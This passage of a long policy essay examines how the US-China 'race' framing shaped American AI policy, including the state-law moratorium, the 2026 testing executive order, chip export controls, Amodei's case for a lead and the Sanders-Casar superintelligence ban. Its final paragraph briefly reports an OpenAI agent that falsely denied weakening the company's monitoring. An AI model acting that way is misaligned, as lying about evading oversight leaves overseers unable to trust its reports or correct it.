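This overlap is weak evidence of influence. Trump had made dominance the goal two months before OpenAI sent its comments, and about 10,000 other people and organisations also commented. Several of his advisers came from investment firms and technology companies that already wanted lighter rules. OpenAI used the same warning about China to support its copyright proposal as its other proposals, but the plan left copyright out. The plan also kept a role for the government in testing frontier models for national security risks, so the administration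 did not treat all oversight as helping China.

There is a little evidence that the plan's wording affected people in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it matches the effect that critics of the race framing predict.

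### The proposed ban on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading advocate in the Senate, had said that month that the way to win was to out-innovate China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

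The House vote does not show that a majority accepted this argument, because the ban was a short passage in an enormous tax and spending bill. The bill passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she did not know it contained the ban and would have voted no if she had known.

On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Cruz had tried to save it by shortening it to five years and adding exceptions, but Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had negotiated that compromise with him, withdrew her support. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Even so, the argument about China had failed to save the ban the only time legislators voted on it directly.

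Senators had strong reasons to resist it. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to losing their powers. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy, and Tennessee already had a law to protect the musicians. Senators could believe China was a threat and still care more about these concerns.

In December 2025 Trump revived the effort to limit state AI laws by signing an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal money if they passed AI laws the administration considered burdensome. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Cruz was still arguing in September that beating China should come before regulation.

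OpenAI moved the other way, and by May 2026 it was promoting state regulation with the White House's approval, according to Semafor. Little more than a year earlier, it had called such laws a possible threat to national security. It may have found the new laws easier to accept, but the change suggests that it had objected to particular rules rather than to all state regulation.

### The executive order of 2026

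In the spring of 2026 the administration began planning some oversight. Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company feared hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. Officials drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before releasing them. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the order.

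Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, when company executives were already on their way to the ceremony. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". This is the strongest evidence in the four cases that the argument mattered, because Trump made the decision and gave the race as his reason the same day.

He had also just heard from people with other concerns. Kahn and Semafor both report that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against the order, although PYMNTS reports that Musk publicly disputed this. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies whose models the government would have been testing. Sacks believes that the United States is in a race with China, but his reported objections to the order do not depend on that belief. They were that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice, that it would delay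 new models, and that a later president could make it compulsory.

The government also had unresolved internal disputes, which can delay an order regardless of concerns about China. The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre to stay in charge of evaluating models, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over that role. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him.

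Trump signed a revised order 12 days later, with no ceremony. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days, and to work with it to select "trusted partners" who get them early.

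Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the cut from 90 days to 30 as the main concession. The real difference may be less than 60 days, because the 30 days in the signed version come before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, and the public may have to wait some time after that. News reports describe the draft's 90 days as ending at release.

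The text states only that this part of the order does not authorise agencies to require licences. Defense One also says, incorrectly, that the order forbids them to. Congress could still create a licensing system, so the clause only partly addresses Sacks's fear about future governments.

The postponement got opponents of oversight a shorter review and a clause about licensing, but it did not end federal testing. China was no further behind on 2 June, when Trump signed the order, than on 21 May, when he refused to, so the race with China cannot explain both decisions. Concern about models like Mythos brought the order back, in a lighter form because of the industry's complaints. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order still doesn't compel companies to share anything.

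The administration has continued to prefer voluntary arrangements. It circulated a draft order that would have created a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

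Warnings about China seem to have been more effective at weakening American rules than at preventing them. Abiri argues that weaker rules would help the United States only if three things are true: a lead gained by deregulating lasts, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and being ahead makes the country safer by more than loosely governed AI endangers it.

### Does a lead last?

Abiri's main evidence is how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted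 $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

Knowledge of how to build AI spreads easily. Researchers change jobs, many developers publish their models' weights, and each level of ability gets cheaper to reach. The price of running a model as good as the first ChatGPT fell 280-fold in about two years.

Small gaps in test scores can mislead, however, once the best models all score near the top of a test such as MMLU. Measured in time, the lead has been steadier. Epoch AI estimated that it averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025. Raschka put the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, about three months behind in early December 2026. These estimates cover different sets of models, so they don't show that the overall lead fell from seven months to three.

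The best reply to Abiri is that a country can stay ahead even if rivals match each of its models within months. American developers led Epoch AI's index throughout those three years. That is a durable lead in one sense, but it does not show that deregulation produced it. The United States was also ahead while Biden's executive order required developers to report some of their safety tests to the government.

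A lead could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. At that rate, a seven-month lead is as large an advantage as a 14-month lead was at the old rate. Abiri answers this kind of argument with the examples of chemical weapons and biotechnology, where he says early rules gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. But those technologies did not help to invent their own successors. His evidence that leads disappear quickly is good for the AI of 2024 but less reliable for a period in which AI does much of the research.

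### How much does regulation slow developers?

The case that regulation burdens AI companies has three parts. Companies have to pay for tests, paperwork and lawyers. They also lose time if they must wait for approval. And if 50 states pass different laws, a developer may have to meet the strictest version of each rule everywhere, or may find that two states' requirements conflict.

Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, cost the industry more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most, and 90% of them reported higher compliance costs. This is a serious objection to applying AI rules to every start-up, but it has less force against SB 53, whose main duties cover only the largest developers.

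The complaint about conflicting state laws is reasonable too, but it is a better argument for a single federal standard than for a ban on state laws. The House's proposal would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

Abiri thinks well-designed rules can even speed companies up. In Britain, financial start-ups that tested products under the regulator's supervision were authorised 40% faster than usual, and those that finished the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. IBM needed 58% less time to clear outside data for use in AI after it adopted common standards for recording where data came from. Abiri also takes a review of 58 studies of environmental rules as evidence that strict but flexible rules encourage innovation.

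These examples show less than Abiri suggests. The British scheme was faster than the ordinary regulated process, but it was not compared with having no regulation. The regulator also chose which firms could take part, and firms that complete such tests are probably better than average. IBM adopted its standards voluntarily. The survey that Abiri presents as early evidence from AI regulation, which showed that investors want clear rules, was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

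His example from medicine could support the argument that regulation would let China win. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and let them charge companies fees. But a ten-month wait would still be longer than the average American lead in AI.

A rule's effect on the American lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and Chinese developers keep improving at the same speed. If the government holds each finished model for a month, developers can work on the next one while they wait, so each release comes a month late but the delays don't accumulate. If a rule instead makes research 10% slower, the United States loses 1.2 months of progress every year.

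| Effect of the rule | Lead after one year | Lead after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Each release waits one month | 6 months | 6 months |
| Each release waits three months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Each release waits 9.9 months | 2.9 months behind | 2.9 months behind |
| Research is 10% slower | 5.8 months | 1 month |

On these figures, a 30-day review would shorten the lead only slightly. A 90-day wait matters more, especially if the lead is four months, the low end of Epoch AI's range, because only about one month would remain. People who objected to the May draft therefore had a reasonable concern about the length of the wait, though companies could have declined to take part. A review before release also would not reduce the developer's lead inside its own laboratory. A Chinese company that copies American models would have to wait for their release too, so the real loss would probably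 be smaller than the loss shown in the table.

The argument also depends on China leaving its own developers alone, but since 2023 China has required security assessments and content reviews before companies offer chatbots to the public. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, waited about six months to launch its Ernie chatbot while regulators assessed it. Abiri rightly uses this case to show that China is not the lawless competitor that American companies describe, but it also shows that regulation can cause a long delay. He also notes that the final 2023 rules were milder than the draft, which had included a general licensing requirement, and that most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks. Officials in both countries have apparently worried that their own rules were too slow.

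### Does being ahead make the country safer?

Many people who want the United States to move fast think the danger is that an authoritarian government will reach very powerful AI first. They argue that such a government could use its advantage to spread surveillance and repression, and that democracies might never catch up. They add that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, because nobody can study how a system fails before it exists. Both points are plausible, but how urgent they are depends partly on whether China is seeking superintelligence, and specialists disagree about that.

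Abiri replies that speed without safeguards endangers the country that wins. He considers three periods, as Dario Amodei did in his 2023 Senate testimony.

His near-term example is disinformation. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated images, or making platforms liable for some of the harm they spread, would make it harder for a foreign government to deceive Americans. But most of those rules apply to social media companies, so a government could adopt them and still leave AI developers largely alone.

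For the following few years, his main worry is biological weapons. A country that stops checking what its models can do, or who is ordering dangerous DNA, could help terrorists faster than it helps its own defenders. This is a stronger case for regulating developers, because only they can test a model before other people get hold of it.

In the long run, he fears AI systems that nobody controls. Such a system would endanger the country that built it as much as any rival, so finishing first would not protect that country. He cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms agreed on safety rules and then resumed the work. The precedent shows that a pause need not end a field, though those biologists, unlike AI developers, did not have hundreds of billions of dollars invested in finishing first.

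Abiri also argues that a careless winner would soon lose its technology to others. As an example, he writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the source he cites describes a 2023 leak of the first LLaMA model. Meta released Llama 3 to the public on purpose. The 2023 leak still supports his general point.

Mythos is a more useful example than any of these because it shows how a lead can help. Anthropic gave the model to the government and to a small group of companies whose software much of the internet depends on, so they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. The White House then stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, citing national security. The administration opposed licensing in principle, but Kahn calls this an ad hoc licensing process.

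The United States was safer in this case both because an American company was ahead and because that company held its model back. A developer with a seven-month lead can spend several of those months on testing and repairs without falling behind. If its government treats each of those months as lost to China, the lead does much less for the country's safety.

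## Chip export controls and the case for staying ahead

Opponents of regulation want to keep the United States ahead by letting American developers move faster. Export controls on chips serve the same goal by making it harder for Chinese developers to catch up, without changing American safety rules. The idea of a race between nations has shaped these controls more than any other policy, so they are a good place to look for what the idea gets right.

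The Cairo Review describes a US strategy under Biden of helping American companies pursue human-level AI while slowing China down. WIRED, as summarised by Transformer, traced the key work on the chip export controls to a small group of officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough. He also said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

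### What the controls restrict

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. This matters because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The limit on chips depends mainly on a score now called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips very quickly, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. Officials have kept revising the rules since.

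| When | What the US government did | Effect on China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for powerful chips with fast connections, and for chip-making equipment | Tighter, but Nvidia could still sell the H800, a powerful chip with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Stopped counting connection speed | Tighter. The H800 became illegal to sell, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
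| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights | Little, because the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April to August 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, then let them resume in return for 15% of the revenue | Tighter, then looser |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let approved customers buy the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue | Looser. The H200 scores almost seven times as high as the H20 |
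| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and required licences for five more countries | Tighter |

The latest change deals with a gap in the older rules, which let a Chinese company rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without any chip entering China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said the new rule brings protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

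The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide that much computing power. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar power to train the model underlying R1, so the limit is low enough to affect serious training projects. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

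BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks the risk of diversion to China is high. Buyers with American parent companies are largely exempt. The government acted during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as its chief executive a week earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

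### Amodei's case for a lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made one of the most influential arguments for the controls. He begins by claiming that powerful AI will decide the balance of power. In his September 2026 essay on pacing the frontier, he wrote that a Chinese lead would enable Chinese projects to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

He concludes that democracies should have the technology before autocracies do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him describing China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, with an autocratic government that already runs a high-tech surveillance state. In 2024 he proposed an "entente strategy", which Transformer says he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. Allied democracies would develop AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. They would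 then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a military with better AI.

Amodei also argues that a lead would give developers time to work on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that with a two-year lead, American developers could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, in his view, the United States would have to fear both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination, and it would have no good options.

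He added that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding its rival back. This is the best argument for export controls, because they could lengthen a lead without any rushing at home. A developer that gets its lead by rushing has already given up some of the caution that the lead was supposed to allow.

By September 2026 Amodei wanted developers to use some of that time. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

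Amodei's plan to gain time has three parts. Companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that, under this plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Amodei therefore also asked the American government to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

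The condition makes the size of the lead very important. Epoch AI's average of seven months and Raschka's more recent figure of about three are both far short of the year or two Amodei would like. If developers used a quarter of their lead for safety, as in Amodei's example, a seven-month lead would give them a little under two months, about as long as Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. A much longer slowdown would need either a bigger lead or China's agreement.

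China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's essay within two days, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In November Amodei again called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so he evidently thinks the two are compatible.

Trump rejected the slowdown on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, arguing that the United States was ahead and should stay there. Amodei also wanted an American lead, but he wanted to use some of it to slow down. 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), whose title complains that Americans bring up China whether or not they want AI to brake, also reports that David Sacks said OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down by themselves if they thought their models were dangerous.

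### Winning by selling

Nvidia and Sacks also want the United States to win, but by selling China more technology. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* explains the worry behind this view, that strict controls encourage competing technologies that may eventually surpass American ones.

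The two sides disagree partly about timing. Amodei expects AI to become decisive within a few years, so he thinks even a temporary shortage of chips could settle the outcome. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) "a distraction". If he is right and the contest lasts for decades, a few months' delay matters much less than whose chips and software the world depends on.

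Krishnan's position has become harder to defend since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The argument for selling also assumes that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American chips if they could buy them. But in 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed to be sold to China. If China intends to replace American chips anyway, sales give its developers more computing power now and may not give the United States much influence later.

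Sales would still bring in revenue that Nvidia could spend on better chips, and they would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Both are real benefits, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in emphasising them. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But it also accepted some cost in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese ones.

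### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that helps to show when a lead makes AI safer. In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

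A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's ability, the more able one wins, and it can afford this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. It would then have almost a 30% chance of success, which it prefers to letting the leader win, because a rival's success is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level, but no further than 0.2, because the other team could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster.

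At enmity 0.5, the leader can stay at 0.4. The other team could still win by dropping to just under 0.2, but it would then have almost a 20% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome it values half as much as its own success. That is worth 0.2, so it has no reason to drop that low.

| Lead | Leader's safety at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
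| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Amodei is therefore right, at least in this model, that a lead can allow the leader to be safer. But halving enmity increases safety exactly as much as doubling the lead. Suppose export controls increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, while the hostility surrounding them raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%.

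Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in their two-team example the follower must decide whether to gamble. How much Chinese developers and officials would fear an American victory therefore matters most. The entente strategy gives them good reason to fear one, since China would have to change its political system or face a stronger military. If the United States presented controls as a way to gain time for safety, they might produce the same lead with less enmity. But the controls would have to change what Chinese leaders expect to happen if China loses, and friendlier wording alone would not do that.

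The lead in the formula is the gap between the two best teams, whatever country they come from. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so it cannot use a seven-month lead over China for safety work if OpenAI is a few weeks behind. This gives Amodei a good reason to want developers in democratic countries to agree on a common pace. Enmity may be lower between American companies than between countries, but more competitors usually make the race more dangerous.

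Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their abilities. The table below applies their formulas to two teams whose abilities can range from 0 to 1.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | At enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 50% | 33% |
| Both teams' abilities | 52% | 30% |

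A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a team that knows a rival is close behind. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If each team already knows its own ability, also knowing its rival's makes the race slightly more dangerous at enmity 1 and slightly safer at enmity 0.5. With five teams that all know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster at enmity 1 is 75%.

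A public ranking that shows Chinese models three months behind may encourage both sides to cut corners, which complicates the case for asking developers to disclose more. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need, and a government cannot verify a slowdown if it knows nothing about the other side.

The model treats the race as a single event with one winner, but real developers release new systems every few months and can change their minds. It also assumes that the leader wants as much safety as its lead allows. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is true of the American government, which they think has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly on the technology could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

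### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case for staying ahead is more urgent if the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first, but its published plans do not suggest that it is. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is about spreading AI through the economy, partly to deal with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it.

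The government's behaviour is consistent with its plans. A serious state project to build AGI would probably need to pool much of the country's computing power, and Transformer found no concerted move to do that. Rendall and colleagues also see less secrecy than they would expect in something like the nuclear arms race.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American competitors. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

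This is good evidence about what China was doing in public, but it cannot rule out a secret project. China's public approach may also be partly a result of the controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital, and that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. If those labs could buy as many chips as they wanted, some might behave more like OpenAI.

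Amodei's argument does not strictly depend on China racing, either. Chinese developers could reach very powerful AI by following a few months behind the Americans, and their government could decide afterwards what to do with it. So the evidence about China's aims weakens the claim that the United States must hurry more than the claim that it should withhold its chips from China.

### Could the controls start the race?

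Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied how American companies use the idea of a race, warns that the idea could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. International relations scholars call this problem a security dilemma. One country takes a step it considers defensive, a rival sees a threat and responds, and the response seems to justify the first country's fears.

Bauschard applies this reasoning to the lead Amodei advocates. He thinks an overwhelming American advantage would look to China like "a closing window". He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

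Rendall and colleagues take the danger of war seriously but give reasons to doubt it. Many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power over data centres. They think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. AI is closer to that point now than it was when the controls began.

Defenders of the controls can reply that China had its own reasons to develop AI. In 2017, five years before the chip rules, its government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI. American restraint might not have changed that goal, and a China with plenty of chips could start racing at any time, whatever it intends today. Controls limit China's capabilities, which are easier to judge than its intentions.

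This reply works better for the chip rules than for talk of dominance. A chip shortage makes it harder for China to race, even if it makes Chinese leaders more eager to try. Talk of winning can make them more eager without limiting them. The worst combination would be loud talk of victory with loose controls, and American policy came close to this in 2025, when the government proclaimed a race for dominance and then agreed to allow sales of the H200 chip to China. Rendall and colleagues take those sales as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing. China could draw the same conclusion, but it would also have the chips.

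There is also some evidence that the controls compete with diplomacy. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now", Trump added, according to ABC News. If he was right about Lutnick, concern for good relations had weakened enforcement. Even so, the government was able to tighten the controls while Trump still planned to talk with Xi. It published the new rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time in 2026.

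### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Executives at Chinese companies have said that chip export controls hold them back. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were holding his company back, whereas a lack of money never had. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said that limited computing resources were the most severe problem and that tighter controls would widen the gap between the two countries in the short term. These statements are fairly persuasive because executives usually have little reason to advertise a weakness, although they might exaggerate this one to persuade Washington to relax the rules or Beijing to give them more help.

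The lead over China does not show whether the export controls work. It did not grow steadily as the controls tightened, but it might have disappeared without them. Nobody can measure their effect directly, because that would require observing how China would have progressed if it could buy unlimited chips.

The controls also let some advanced technology through. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that reports of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had evaded them. Some of the technology was legal when companies bought it. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. When people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, Amodei pointed to such purchases, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*. His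 argument is reasonable, because R1's success is weak evidence of what strict controls would do. But supporters then cannot credit the controls with the whole American lead, since American companies also had far more money.

A shortage of computing power made Chinese developers more efficient. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that they had to compensate with better algorithms and engineering. Export controls were only one cause of the shortage, since Chinese chips were also worse and Chinese companies had much less capital. Efficiency does not fully replace chips. A developer that learns to do twice as much with each chip still benefits from having twice as many, and American developers can adopt the same methods once a Chinese company publishes them.

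It is harder to show that the controls led Chinese companies to release their weights, though the idea is plausible. A developer without enough chips to serve customers around the world can publish its model and let other companies run it, gaining users and a reputation without more data centres. But a chip shortage can also give a company a reason to charge for access, so that it earns as much as possible from each chip. Alibaba closed its best models and later changed its mind, while ByteDance never opened its own. Both faced the same American controls, so the controls cannot explain why their choices differed.

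## Party politics in the United States

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who votes with the Democrats, held a public discussion at the Capitol about the dangers of AI. Two of his four guests were Chinese scientists, who joined online. Sanders wanted the kind of cooperation that treating AI as a race is thought to discourage, and his critics responded mainly by talking about China. It is less clear whether such arguments have also increased disagreement between Republican and Democratic voters.

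### The Sanders panel

The speakers included Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The fourth speaker was Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They wanted scientists in the United States and China to work together on global safety standards. Xue accepted that the two governments are rivals, but Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that he asked for "safe zones" where they could still cooperate. Krueger thought AI companies could build superintelligence within five years.

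Much of the criticism was about the guests. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* pointed out that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry, and that Zeng has ties to the same committee. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, wrote that Sanders was working with people closely linked to the Communist Party. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat*. Doug Kelly of the Meta-funded American Edge Project claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to turn Americans against data centres. Transformer quotes him as saying politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it".

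The scientists' ties to the government might make it hard for Xue or Zeng to criticise Chinese policy in public. But if Americans refused to talk to anyone connected to the Chinese state, they could talk only to Chinese scientists who have little influence over that policy.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting "foreign nationals" to tell Americans how to regulate AI. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*). He was objecting to Chinese standards, but the panel had called for joint ones. Sanders told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could do the same (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). Bessent later took a leading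 role in talks with China.

Others called for cooperation despite the attacks. In April, Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the risk. By September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI tries to win over conservatives, called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports both appeals.

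### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, becoming the first prominent American politician to propose this, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His co-sponsor was Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They unveiled the bill on 23 September, while Xi was visiting Washington.

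The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

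Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a lower threshold for superintelligence than most people do. Its definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help someone design a biological weapon.

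Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits. This is a serious problem for the bill as written. For example, the OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring could easily count as deceiving people.

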